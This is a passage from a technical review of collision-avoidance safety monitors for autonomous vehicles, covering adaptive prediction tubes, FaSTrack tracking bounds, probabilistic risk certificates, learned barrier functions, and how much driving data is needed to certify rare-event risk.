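If the driver is clearly a follower, the remaining paths mostly involve slowing down, and the tube shrinks. If neither role explains the driver's movements, the software assigns almost all the probability to β = 0.1. With β that low, the paths are about equally likely, so the software keeps them all and the tube returns to its full size, which gives full worst-case protection.

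The researchers simulated merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 runs for each kind of driver. The override score measures how often the safety monitor took control from the planner.

| Scenario and driver | Override score, full tube | Override score, adaptive tube | Gain in the ego vehicle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, driver fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
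| Roundabout, driver fits it roughly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, driver ignores the ego vehicle | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, driver fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway, driver fits it roughly | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway, driver ignores the ego vehicle | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

The adaptive monitor intervened far less often than the full tube with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often with those who did not. Neither monitor allowed a collision, but this is limited evidence of safety, because a monitor that allowed a collision in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without one.

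The researchers also tested the method with one half removed at a time. A version that inferred the driver's role but not β collided in 25% of roundabout runs with the driver who ignored the ego vehicle. It could not detect that neither role fitted, so it kept the tube too small. A version that inferred β but assumed that drivers never react had no collisions, but it treated cooperation as unpredictability and intervened about as often with a cooperative driver as the full tube did.

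On 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars, the adaptive tube was considerably smaller than the full one and classified fewer interactions as unsafe. Real drivers still broke its limits, and even the limits of a tube based on the controls the other driver was about to use. Tian and colleagues conclude that their monitor is still more cautious than people.

They also argue that it stays protective, because on average it was larger than the tube based on the driver's actual next controls. An average cannot establish this, because the tube has to be large enough at the moment when a driver does something dangerous, and a replay of traffic without crashes contains few such moments.

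### Late detection, sudden changes and rare actions

These monitors can react too late, because the first evidence that a driver does not fit the model may be the manoeuvre that causes the crash. Tian and colleagues compare two seconds of movement at a time, in which a car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres. However, one very unlikely action can be enough to change the belief, as in the example with β. In their simulations, a driver who ignored the ego vehicle caused no collisions with the full method, but that driver held the same controls throughout, so the monitor had evidence from the start. A driver who cooperates for five seconds and then looks down at a phone would be a harder test.

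Bayes' rule makes such a change harder to detect the longer the driver has behaved well. In the example with β, suppose the driver yields ten times and then accelerates. The ego vehicle still assigns a 99% probability to β being 3, and only a 0.5% probability to another acceleration.

Fisac and colleagues address this by letting the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. If the belief moves a tenth of the way back each time, the same ten yields bring the probability of β = 3 to only 92%. One acceleration then cuts it to 8%, and the predicted chance of another rises above 25%. However, the ego vehicle can never become fully confident. The predicted chance of acceleration stays above 2% however long the driver keeps yielding, so a planner with a strict limit on risk may keep the vehicle waiting.

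Forgetting does not help when a driver swerves without warning. Leung and colleagues make a related criticism, that an adaptive monitor is only as good as its prediction model. The monitor detects errors only after the model has made them, so it cannot warn that a model that has been right so far is about to be wrong.

Discarding unlikely paths creates a separate problem, because drivers do sometimes take them. The limit of 0.001 applies to each path rather than to the combined probability of the discarded paths. If the software generates 300 paths and 200 of them have a probability of 0.0005 each, it discards all 200, even though there is a 10% chance that the driver will take one of them. The limit also has to suit the number of paths, because with more than 1,000 equally likely paths, every one would fall below it.

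Tian and colleagues reply that their monitor adds a safety margin by guarding against the most extreme control found in any remaining path at any moment in the two seconds. This margin helps when a driver combines ordinary controls in an unusual way, but not if only the discarded paths include a hard swerve.

A stronger reply is that keeping every path makes the car more cautious on every trip. With the full tube, the simulated ego vehicle abandoned a roundabout merge even though a cooperative driver was making room for it. The limit on braking in RSS involves the same trade-off. But a fleet that passes a million drivers will still meet a one-in-a-thousand action about 1,000 times, so engineers need to know how often the discarded actions occur on real roads, not just how often the model predicts them.

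### How people drive near erratic drivers

Human drivers seem to make a similar adjustment. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) describes two rewards learned from recorded lane changes on American and German highways. One contained ordinary features, such as speed and time to collision. The other also gave more weight to a possible collision with a neighbouring car if that car had been behaving unpredictably. The researchers measured unpredictability by how far a standard prediction network had misjudged the car's position over the previous 0.2 seconds.

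On 163 lane changes not used for learning, the second reward produced paths that were 5.9% closer to the real ones on average, with improvements of 1% to 14% depending on the recording. In one case, a car in the target lane sped up as the driver was moving over. The real driver waited, and so did the simulated driver with the second reward, but the simulated driver with the ordinary reward cut in.

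Samavi and colleagues caution that the second reward had more features, and that almost any added feature might improve the fit. The fit also improved on lane changes not used in fitting, so the extra features are less likely to have fitted only noise, but they may reflect something other than unpredictability. Erratic driving was also rare in the recordings.

The second reward was sometimes too cautious. When a car in front unexpectedly sped up and pulled away, the simulated driver, unlike the real one, kept its distance even though the danger was decreasing. A monitor based on β can make the same mistake because it measures how surprising a movement is, not how dangerous.

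### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner with a built-in check of fit. The planner revises its predictions of other drivers as it plans, and relies less on these revisions if recent ones have often been wrong. The check improved the planner's time-to-collision score on both benchmarks, and the gain was much larger for lane changes among simulated drivers that had learned their behaviour from data.

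Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that keeps a range of possible accelerations for each nearby car, without using a reward or a set of driver types. The range starts at only ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. Whenever a driver exceeds the range, the software widens it just enough to include the new acceleration. The software uses the range to work out everywhere the car could be over the next 4 seconds.

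A single observation can have a large effect. With accelerations of up to 0.2 m/s², a car can be at most 1.6 metres from where constant speed would take it after 4 seconds. If its driver brakes once at 3 m/s², that distance grows to 24 metres. The range of accelerations never narrows again, so the braking permanently affects predictions for that driver, whereas its effect on a belief about β gradually fades.

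The planner prepares two paths that share their first 0.4 seconds. One is efficient and avoids only the most likely positions of the other cars. The other is a backup that avoids every position in the learned range. The table gives results from simulations based on recorded highway traffic:

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance to another car | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths, but ignores the range | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s |
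| Two paths, fixed range of ±3 m/s² | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Two paths, learned range | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s |
| One path, learned range | 0% | 5.6 m | 14.3 m/s |

With both the learned range and the backup path, the car had no collisions and drove almost as fast as it did with the planner that ignored the range. Learning the range was not enough by itself, since the planner that did so with only one path was the slowest of the four. The number of runs was probably small, because the other planners' collision rates of 27% and 18% match three and two collisions in 11 runs.

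Yang and colleagues prove that a safe path will always remain available as long as other drivers stay within the learned range of accelerations. The starting range of ±0.2 m/s² is deliberately too narrow, so the condition fails the first time a driver brakes firmly. The software widens the range within a fraction of a second, but the proof does not cover that interval. Engineers could avoid this by starting with every acceleration a car is physically capable of, but the ego vehicle would then be as cautious around every driver as it is under the full worst-case assumption.

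## Safety guarantees from a simplified model of the car itself

A self-driving car's planner uses a simplified model of the car, so the real car always strays somewhat from the planned path. This error can cause a collision even if the planner assumes the worst about other drivers. Engineers can calculate a limit on the error before the car drives and add it to the safety margin. They can then combine this margin with a prediction of what the other driver will do to calculate the risk of a collision.

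### What a simplified self-model leaves out

A planner compares many possible paths in every cycle, and simulating the tyres in detail for each would take too long, so it uses a cruder model, usually one of the first two in this table.

| Self-model | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moving point | Position | Heading, and how long the car takes to change speed or direction |
| Steering geometry | Position, heading and speed | Tyre slip |
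| Single-track model with tyre forces | Also sideways speed and rate of turn | Body roll, and differences between the left and right wheels |

The steering-geometry model treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels roll exactly where they point:

turn rate = (speed / distance between axles) × tan(steering angle)

If a car's axles are 2.8 metres apart and its front wheels are turned by 5°, it turns at 18° per second when driving at 10 m/s. This needs a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s², which is easy on a dry road. At 20 m/s, the model predicts twice the turn rate, and the sideways acceleration rises to 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The model has no term for grip, so a planner that relies on it alone would accept both turns.

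### How FaSTrack limits the error

Enlarging every obstacle by a margin that seems big enough is a common remedy, but it guarantees nothing. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate a margin that the vehicle provably stays within. It uses two models of the same vehicle. The *planning model* is simple enough to plan with in real time, and the *tracking model* is more detailed and includes disturbances, such as wind, up to a stated strength.

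*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same work, applies the method to a simulated car. The planning model has a position and a heading, moves at a constant 0.1 units per second, and can change its rate of turn instantly. The tracking model also has a speed and a rate of turn, which it can change only gradually, and small disturbances push it off course.

The calculation is a game of pursuit, much like the one behind the worst-case tubes for other drivers. The car tries to stay close to the plan, while the plan and the disturbances try to get away from it. For a starting situation r, which describes the car relative to the plan, the outcome is

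V(r) = the largest error from now on if both sides play as well as they can

The lowest value of V gives the *tracking error bound*. V is the largest error in all the time still to come. As time passes, less of that time remains, so the largest error in it can't increase. If the car starts where V is lowest and always makes its best move, V therefore never rises and the error never exceeds the bound.

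A real planner does not try to escape from its own car. Assuming that it does makes the bound valid for every path the planner might choose, so engineers can do the calculation once, without knowing the roads. On the road, the software then repeats four steps:

1. It enlarges each obstacle it has sensed by the tracking error bound.
2. The planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles with the simple model.
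3. If the car is well inside the bound, an ordinary controller steers it along the path.
4. If the car reaches the edge of the bound, a safety controller takes over and applies the best move from the game, which it looks up in a stored table.

In the car example, the error bound is 0.065 units, the distance the planned car covers in about two thirds of a second. The actual error stayed below 0.05 units whenever the safety controller was in use, because the simulated disturbances were random and the planned path was not chosen to get away from the car. Planning took about 66 milliseconds per cycle, and looking up the safety control took about 2 milliseconds.

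The slowest step is the calculation done beforehand, which took about 23 hours for a grid of 55 million situations, each described by the tracking model's five numbers. Adding a sixth number with 30 possible values would extend the calculation to about a month. Chen and colleagues describe five numbers as the limit for this way of solving the game, although some vehicles allow a shortcut. For example, Herbert and colleagues modelled a quadcopter with ten numbers, but its motion along each axis is independent, so they could solve three small games instead of one large one.

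The quadcopter also shows how much room a crude planning model can require. The planner treated the quadcopter as a point that could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and reverse instantly. A real quadcopter has to tilt first, and this one also had to cope with wind of up to 0.1 m/s. The resulting bound was 0.81 metres in every direction.

A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose the planned car starts moving sideways at 1 m/s with no delay, and the real car can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². The real car needs half a second to reach that speed, and by then it is 0.25 metres behind. In general the lag is v²/2a, where v is the planned sideways speed and a is the real car's sideways acceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the lag. The full bound is larger because the planned car may swerve back before the real car has caught up.

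For some pairs of models, the gap between the planned car and the real one has no fixed bound. If the planned car can do 20 m/s and the real one only 15 m/s, the gap can grow by 5 metres every second. Chen and colleagues extended the method to such cases with a bound that grows over time. Engineers can often avoid the problem by choosing a slower planning model.

The guarantee also depends on the sensors. The quadcopter has to detect an obstacle from at least roughly 1.7 metres away (twice the bound plus one planning step), and the simulated sensor had a range of 2 metres. The obstacles in these examples were also stationary.

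The game compares the plan with the tracking model, not with the real vehicle. The model describes the car with five numbers and does not include tyres. Its disturbance terms can account for slip of up to 0.02 units per second along each axis, or a fifth of the planned speed. If a real car slid faster than that, the proof would not apply.

### Adding the other driver's probabilities

FaSTrack gives a worst-case bound on how far the ego vehicle can stray from its plan, but no guarantee about where anyone else will be. Fisac and colleagues, who also developed the method of estimating model confidence, combined this bound with a probabilistic prediction of a person's movements.

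Let x be the planned position at some moment and E the set of tracking errors the bound allows. The real vehicle is then somewhere in x + E. Next, take every position y of the other agent that would mean a collision with at least one point in x + E. These positions form the enlarged collision zone, H. Finally, add up the predicted probability that the other agent is in that zone:

P(collision at this moment) ≤ Σ P(y), summed over every y in H

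The sum is an upper bound because the vehicle's real position is always in x + E, whatever the actual tracking error. H therefore includes every position of the other agent that would cause a real collision. The planner rejects a planned position if the sum exceeds a threshold that engineers choose, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%.

Here is the same calculation for two cars in a line, with invented numbers. A collision means that their centres come within 5 metres of each other. The driver model predicts that the other car will be 9 metres from the ego vehicle's planned position, with a bell-shaped error. If e is the tracking error bound, σ the standard deviation of the prediction and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

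risk = Φ((5 + e − 9) / σ)

| Tracking error bound | Standard deviation of the other car's position | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.5 m | 0.4% |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0% (just under the limit) |
| 1 m | 1.5 m | 2.3% |
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 8% |

With a bound of 1 metre, the planner rejects the position and looks for another. It needs a predicted distance of 9.5 metres to get back to 1%, compared with 9.0 metres for a bound of 0.5 metres. Each extra metre of tracking error requires exactly one more metre of road, and the guarantee still holds.

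In the last row, by contrast, the software assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 metres for the other driver's position, but the true value is 2.5. The planner calculates a risk of 1.0% and goes ahead, when the true risk is 8%. The margin for tracking error does not make up for this, because the risk would still be 5.5% even if the ego vehicle followed its plan perfectly. An error in the predicted position can be worse. If the other driver will be 7 metres away instead of the predicted 9, the risk is 16% even if the assumed standard deviation is correct.

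A crude model of the car itself therefore makes the car leave more room, but if its model of other drivers is wrong, the stated risk is also wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe even "absolute safety" as "only absolute according to the model". Their estimate of β widens the prediction after a person behaves unexpectedly, so it can correct the standard deviation only after the car has observed some of that behavior.

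### From one moment to a whole path

The formula gives the risk at one moment, but a passenger cares about the risk over the whole path. An exact answer would require the probability of every path the other agent might take, which Fisac and colleagues considered too slow to calculate in real time. They used the highest risk at any single moment instead:

P(collision anywhere on the path) ≈ the largest P(collision at moment t)

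This step is the weak one in the certificate because the chance of a collision at some point can be much larger than the chance at the worst moment, though never smaller. The paper therefore describes its figure as an optimistic lower bound, but a guarantee that risk stays below 1% needs an upper bound.

Suppose the ego vehicle crosses a junction while another car approaches. The cars would collide after three seconds if the other driver brakes gently, after two and a half if the driver holds speed, and after two if the driver accelerates. Each of these collisions has a probability of 0.8%. The planner accepts the path because the risk at any one moment is never above 0.8%. But the driver can take only one of the three actions, so the probabilities add up to a total collision risk of 2.4%.

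Fisac and colleagues did not simply add up the risks, because a person who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later, and a sum would count the same collision many times. If a three-second path has 30 such moments, keeping the sum below 1% requires an average risk per moment below 0.033%. In the example with two cars in a line and a tracking error bound of 0.5 metres, the planner would then need a distance of 10.6 metres throughout instead of 9.0. It would also rely on the far tail of the prediction, where driver models are hardest to check.

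They defend the approximation on the grounds that the robot keeps replanning, so it does not have to complete a path that looked safe at the start. If the person moves towards the robot, the calculated risk rises and the robot changes course before a collision.

This works if the danger builds slowly compared with the time the robot needs to react. The slow quadcopter in the study had little momentum, but a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and 19 metres to stop. Replanning may well prevent a crash if another driver drifts across the lane over four seconds, but it can't if the driver swerves across in one second.

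Replanning also fails to help when the risk never rises beforehand. Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 0.5% chance each second of swerving without warning, too late for the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. Every new plan has a risk of 0.5% at its worst moment, which is below the 1% limit, so the limit never makes the planner change course. Over ten seconds, the total risk is 4.9%.

The defence therefore gives good reason to think that the true risk is often lower than the risk of completing the original plan, but it does not set an upper limit on the true risk. A planner could get closer to an upper limit by simulating complete paths for the other driver and counting those that lead to a collision at any moment. With 1,000 simulated paths, a risk of 1% would produce about ten collisions. This method handles the overlap between moments correctly, but its estimate still depends on the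 driver model, which generates every path.

### Learning the errors of both models

FaSTrack assumes fixed limits on the disturbances. If the limits are wide enough for every road, the margin is larger than the car usually needs. The car can instead learn the model's errors while driving. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) does this for the robot's own motion and for the motion of the agents around it.

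Their method relies on a control barrier function, h, which is again positive where the robot is safe:

h = (speed at which the gap is opening) + √(a_max × (distance − D))

Here a_max is the acceleration the robot can count on in any direction, and D is the smallest distance allowed. The opening speed is negative when the two are getting closer. If a_max is 4 m/s² and the robot is 16 metres outside D, the square root is 8 m/s. Approaching at 6 m/s gives h = 2, which is safe, and approaching at 10 m/s gives h = −2. The robot could brake from a closing speed of 11.3 m/s to zero within those 16 metres, so the formula includes some safety margin.

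At each step, a filter takes the control the planner has asked for and finds the closest one that satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, an h of 2 may fall to 1.6 in one step but no further. The robot can approach the limit more and more slowly, but it can't cross it. If the requested control already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

To calculate h for the next step, the filter predicts where the robot and the other agent will be, and both predictions contain errors. Cheng and colleagues measured these errors by comparing each predicted step with what happened. They then used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a quantity from measurements in similar situations and gives a standard deviation for its estimate. The standard deviation is larger where there are fewer similar measurements.

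The filter turns each estimate into a range that should contain the true error with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the safety threshold. It then requires the condition on h to hold for every error in the range. The researchers rearranged this requirement into a form that a computer can solve fast enough to use at every step.

They tested the filter in 1,000 simulated runs with 3 to 12 other agents and δ set to 5%. About half of the agents headed for their goals and ignored everyone else, while the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees. The robot collided in 1.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% for a filter that treated its models as exact. The robot kept only slightly further away with the learned ranges, with an average margin of 7.4 units in runs without a collision, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary filter.

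The paper's theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the robot stays safe, but the proof uses an error range that holds for one step at a time. As with the quadcopter's certificate, a limit on the risk at each moment does not limit the risk of a whole trip. If the range contains the true error 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it contains the error for 100 steps in a row is 0.6%. Most errors outside the range do no harm, because they are small or push the agents apart. The 98.5% of runs without a collision is therefore a good experimental result that seems to fit the theorem, but it does not follow from it.

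The Gaussian process also learned from simulations of the same kinds of agents used in the test. Cheng and colleagues call bell-shaped errors a strong assumption that may not hold in general, and point out that real agents often have several distinct options. If a driver is equally likely to brake at 4 m/s² or hold speed, a single bell curve is centred on braking at 2 m/s², which the driver will not do.

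The proof also requires the robot to be able to accelerate in every direction, a limitation that matters at junctions. A moving car probably meets this condition, but the researchers note that a stationary one does not, because it can't move sideways.

*Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) shows that a less precise bound can keep a robot from completing its task. In one example, the paper compares three versions of a safety filter. One uses a learned estimate of the model's error, with a bound that adapts to the data, and the other two are more conservative. All three kept the robot within its safety limits, but only the one with the learned estimate brought it to its targets. In one of the conservative versions, the filter never switched off, so the planner was never fully in control.

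### Separate models of the car and the traffic

Some learned systems use one network to predict both the ego vehicle and the traffic around it. Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* that this wastes the network's capacity, because the ego vehicle responds to its controls in a simple, predictable way, while other drivers might do many different things. They instead calculated the ego vehicle's motion from steering geometry and had the network predict only the traffic, as a sequence of overhead images of the road.

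They tested several versions on recordings from Interstate 80. In one test the other cars replayed their recorded paths, and in the second, learned policies drove them, so they could react. The ranges in the table come from using two different policies for the other cars.

| Version | Crashes, replayed traffic | Crashes, reacting traffic | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for everything, learned policy | 25.2% | 5.7–9.5% | 1.2 ms |
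| Steering geometry linked to a traffic network, learned policy | 15.1% | 1.0–1.1% | 1.2 ms |
| Steering geometry linked to a traffic network, model predictive control | 25.4% | 3.3–4.2% | 1,163 ms |
| Steering geometry and traffic network fully separate, model predictive control | 13.2% | 1.5–1.7% | 510 ms |

In the fully separate version, the network predicts the traffic once, as if the ego vehicle kept its current speed and did not turn. The planner then tests different controls against this fixed prediction. This halves the computing time, but the method is still too slow for a real car, since each step represents only a tenth of a second.

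A fixed prediction leaves out how other drivers react, so a simulated car may drive straight through the ego vehicle. Sobal and colleagues kept the planning horizon short for this reason, and argue that following a lane does not need long plans. In one test, the car ahead braked suddenly, and only the fully separate version avoided a crash. The researchers suggest that it did well partly because it did not expect the car ahead to respond. But at a merge, assuming that other drivers don't react would leave out the yielding that the ego vehicle needs to predict.

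Part of the improvement over the single network came from a penalty for leaving the road, which the newer versions also had. When the researchers added this penalty to the single network, its crash rate fell to between 2.1% and 3.3% with reacting traffic but stayed at about 25% with replayed traffic. The simulated ego vehicle obeyed its controls perfectly, so the steering geometry was exact. The study therefore supports using a known model of the car itself where there is one, but it doesn't show how much error in that model a planner can tolerate.

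In *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bethge, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2023) make the same division but use Gaussian processes to model the other driver. They trained a separate one for each intention, using recordings of cars turning left, turning right and going straight on at a junction. They model the ego vehicle with simple steering geometry and assume that this model is exact. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the predicted car for every intention that is still likely, plus a margin for the uncertainty of each prediction.

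Bethge and colleagues set the margin using *Chebyshev's inequality*, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. For 99% confidence, it requires a margin of 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for a bell curve. In the example with two cars in a line, a standard deviation of 1.5 metres would give a margin of 15 metres instead of about 4. The larger margin protects against a prediction with the wrong shape and, to some extent, one with the wrong mean or spread, but they say that guaranteeing safety when the mean or spread is wrong is still an open problem.

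The planner ignores any intention with a probability below 15%, and the guarantee has to allow for this:

P(safe distance kept) ≥ 1 − ω − (total probability of the ignored intentions)

Here ω is the chance that the driver strays outside the margin for the predicted manoeuvre. If ω is 1% and the planner has ignored a 14% chance of a left turn, the guarantee falls to 85%. The 10 standard deviations then make little difference, because most of the remaining risk comes from the ignored turn.

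The demonstration of the planner used one simulated crossing, in which a recorded car approached from the ego vehicle's right and turned right. The software needed about 3.4 seconds to rule out that the car would go straight, and the ego vehicle slowed down and let it pass. The predictions extended only 1.6 seconds ahead. For right-turning cars, the margins held in all 114 recordings at that length, but failed in two when the predictions were one step (0.04 seconds) longer.

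### Tests on vehicles, and what happens on ice

More recently, Floch, Péni and Tóth (2025) tested a learned model of the car itself on a physical vehicle, a one-tenth-scale electric car. In *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, they used Gaussian processes to correct the car's steering and speed control. Their controller chooses movements that will provide the most information about the car, much as a probing planner does with another driver.

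They also calculate a limit on the total squared tracking error relative to the size of the planned motion. This limit holds for a set of possible vehicles, such as cars with slightly different dynamics. It is useful for comparing controllers, but it can't simply replace the tracking error bound in a collision certificate. A car that is 1 metre off course for one second has the same total squared error as a car that is 10 centimetres off course for 100 seconds, but only the first is likely to hit something.

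*SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) tested a learned correction on a real vehicle. A Gaussian process slows down as it collects data, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *SPLIT* therefore calibrates everything that hardly changes, such as the car's mass and the distance between its axles, and learns only the errors in the tyre forces, which vary with the road, the temperature and wear. It also divides the possible driving conditions into small regions, each with its own data set, so a new measurement affects only one region's data.

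They report that the corrected model became more accurate during driving, improved control in aggressive manoeuvres and worked in new situations. Where there is no data, the correction fades to zero and the car falls back on the ordinary physical model. The work focuses on accuracy and speed and does not try to bound the worst-case tracking error.

The tyres are also the most likely reason for a tracking error bound to fail. Suppose engineers have calculated a bound of 0.5 metres for a car that can always brake at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, the planned stop takes 19 metres. On a road where the tyres can provide only 2 m/s², the car needs 56 metres and ends up 37 metres beyond the planned position. No controller can prevent this, because the engineers calculated the bound using braking that the car no longer has. A burst tyre or a gust stronger than the assumed limit would invalidate the bound in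 the same way.

A Gaussian process may not detect the change either. Cheng and colleagues point out that its standard deviation depends on which situations it has data for, not on how well its predictions fitted them. If a car has often driven at 15 m/s with a certain steering angle on dry roads, the same speed and angle on ice count as familiar. Unless grip is one of the inputs, the software gives a narrow range around the wrong answer until it has enough new measurements.

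Engineers could calculate the bound for the most slippery road they expect, but the car would then drive on every road as if it were icy. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the grip during driving and passes the estimate to the planner. In simulations with friction coefficients from 0.2 (typical of packed snow) to 1.05 (a very good dry surface), the car needed 24.4% less time than a conservative version.

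The most dangerous mistake is to overestimate the grip. The planner then chooses manoeuvres that need more force than the tyres can provide, so the tyres start to slide and the model no longer describes the car's behaviour. Measurements taken during the slide would also corrupt the estimate. Zhou and colleagues' software therefore monitors how much the tyre force rises as wheel slip increases. On a tyre with grip to spare, more slip produces more force, but close to the limit the force levels off. When that happens, the software stops learning and lowers its estimate of the grip, which makes the planner more cautious.

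The controller is also guaranteed to keep the error in forward speed below 0.05 m/s, even while the estimate is still wrong, so over five seconds the car can be at most 0.25 metres ahead of or behind its plan. The guarantee covers only forward speed, not sideways sliding, and it holds only if the grip is within a range engineers set in advance and the tyres are not already sliding. On a sudden patch of ice, the monitor can react only once the tyres have begun to lose their grip.

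## How small a collision risk driving data can certify

A collision certificate combines the ego vehicle's tracking error with predicted probabilities for the other driver, and engineers must choose the highest collision risk it allows. Fisac and colleagues allowed a 1% risk at any moment, which is far too high for a car in daily traffic. But a stricter limit is only useful if the driver model accurately predicts events that rare, and the model is trained on a finite amount of recorded driving.

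### What a safety threshold means on the road

The *safety threshold*, δ, is the highest probability of a violation that a guarantee allows over a stated period. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, use a period of 10 seconds. The average driving time between violations is then 10 seconds divided by δ:

| δ per 10 seconds | Average time between violations |
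|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 years of non-stop driving |
| 10⁻⁸ | 32 years of non-stop driving |

The lowest risk threshold they found in earlier work on planning around people was 0.001. They estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers' collision risk is below 10⁻⁷, and they argue that self-driving cars need a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

The human crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, the human benchmark in Waymo's crash comparison works out to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per 10 seconds for crashes with any reported injury, and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with serious injury or death. A car that met the 10⁻⁸ target would therefore have violations of any kind less often than people have serious crashes.

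### A test on German highways

Cheng and colleagues tested whether common driver models are accurate at such low thresholds, using 10-second paths from drone recordings of German highways. They made the task much easier than it would be on the road. For every path in the test, the training data contained similar traffic and paths that stayed within 2 feet of it for the first 2 seconds. They also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for. Each prediction had to be accurate for only 2 seconds, because a planner would soon replan.

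For a given δ, a model produces a region that the driver is expected to leave with probability δ. The researchers compared δ with how often real drivers left the region. They also tested some of the models in the table on invented data.

| Driver model | Lowest δ in earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (Gaussian) | 0.001 | Reasonable down to about 0.01, highly inaccurate below |
| Mixture of two to four bell curves | Not listed separately | No better at low δ |
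| Noisy-rational model | 0.01 | Reduces to a bell curve in this test, with the same errors |
| Quantile regression (the smallest tube holding a share 1 − δ of recorded paths) | 0.05 | Much better than a bell curve above 0.1, then quickly worse |
| Scenario optimisation (a region drawn around all sampled paths) | 0.01 | Errs on the safe side, but 40,000 paths reach only about 10⁻⁴ |
| Hidden Markov model (a belief over a few intentions) | 0.01 | Can rarely be sure enough of the intention |

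A bell curve underestimates the risk of rare swerves because its width comes almost entirely from ordinary driving. Suppose drivers' sideways positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, but one driver in 10,000 swerves 3.7 metres into the next lane. Including the swerves raises the fitted standard deviation only to 0.302 metres. The fitted curve puts the chance that a driver moves more than 1.5 metres to that side at about 1 in 3 million, but the true chance is 1 in 10,000. More data would not help, because 0.302 is already the correct standard deviation.

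A fitted bell curve can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Cheng and colleagues fitted one to 10,000 invented data points and checked it on 10 million more. It was accurate when the points followed a bell curve. With one kind of added noise, it overestimated the violation rate by orders of magnitude. With another, the true rate was more than ten times the predicted one.

On the highway data, the region at five standard deviations, which corresponds to a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷, reached into the neighbouring lanes, so a planner that kept out of it could hardly drive alongside another car.

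The result for the noisy-rational model depends on the researchers' choice to score each path by its distance from a single best path, which makes the formula a bell curve. A reward with separate features for lanes and other cars can have several peaks, so it need not produce a bell curve. But it would still be fitted mostly to ordinary driving, so its probability for a sudden swerve would be an extrapolation.

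Cheng also led the 2020 study of learned barrier functions, which modelled other agents' errors with bell curves. The 2021 paper criticises that method, among others.

### Why more recordings help so slowly

Quantile regression doesn't assume a bell curve, so more data should improve it. Cheng and colleagues varied the amount of training data and looked for the smallest δ at which the expected and observed violation rates roughly agreed. This smallest δ was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so halving it takes twice as many recordings. If that trend holds, reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

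The projection goes far beyond the measured range, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the data available since 2021 fall far short of it. Waymo's cars had driven about 437 million kilometres without a human driver by June 2026, and the projected trillion kilometres is about 2,300 times as much. A car records several other drivers at once, but even if ten were always in view, the total would be more than 200 times too small.

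A result from learning theory explains the trend. Deciding which paths belong inside the predicted region is a classification problem, and the number of examples N that it requires is at least proportional to

(1/δ) × ln(1/δ) + VC/δ

VC is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the boundary is. It is the largest number of examples that the boundary can split into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. A single cut-off, with everything below it inside, has a VC dimension of 1. A tube whose shape changes with the position of every nearby car has a much larger VC dimension, and each adjustable part of its boundary needs its own rare examples.

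The 1/δ arises because a rare behavior may be missing from the data. If drivers do something with probability δ in each recording, the chance that N independent recordings contain no example is about e^(−Nδ). That chance is 37% with 1/δ recordings and 5% with 3/δ. For a δ of 10⁻⁸, a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once requires 300 million recordings. The 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's 2025 scaling study contain about 161 million ten-second stretches, in which we would expect to see the recorded driver do it 1.6 times.

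Ordinary driving is also a poor substitute for the missing examples. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes how people in emergencies may brake, swerve or freeze, depending on their skill, their attention and the traffic around them, and concludes that simple distributions may not capture this variation.

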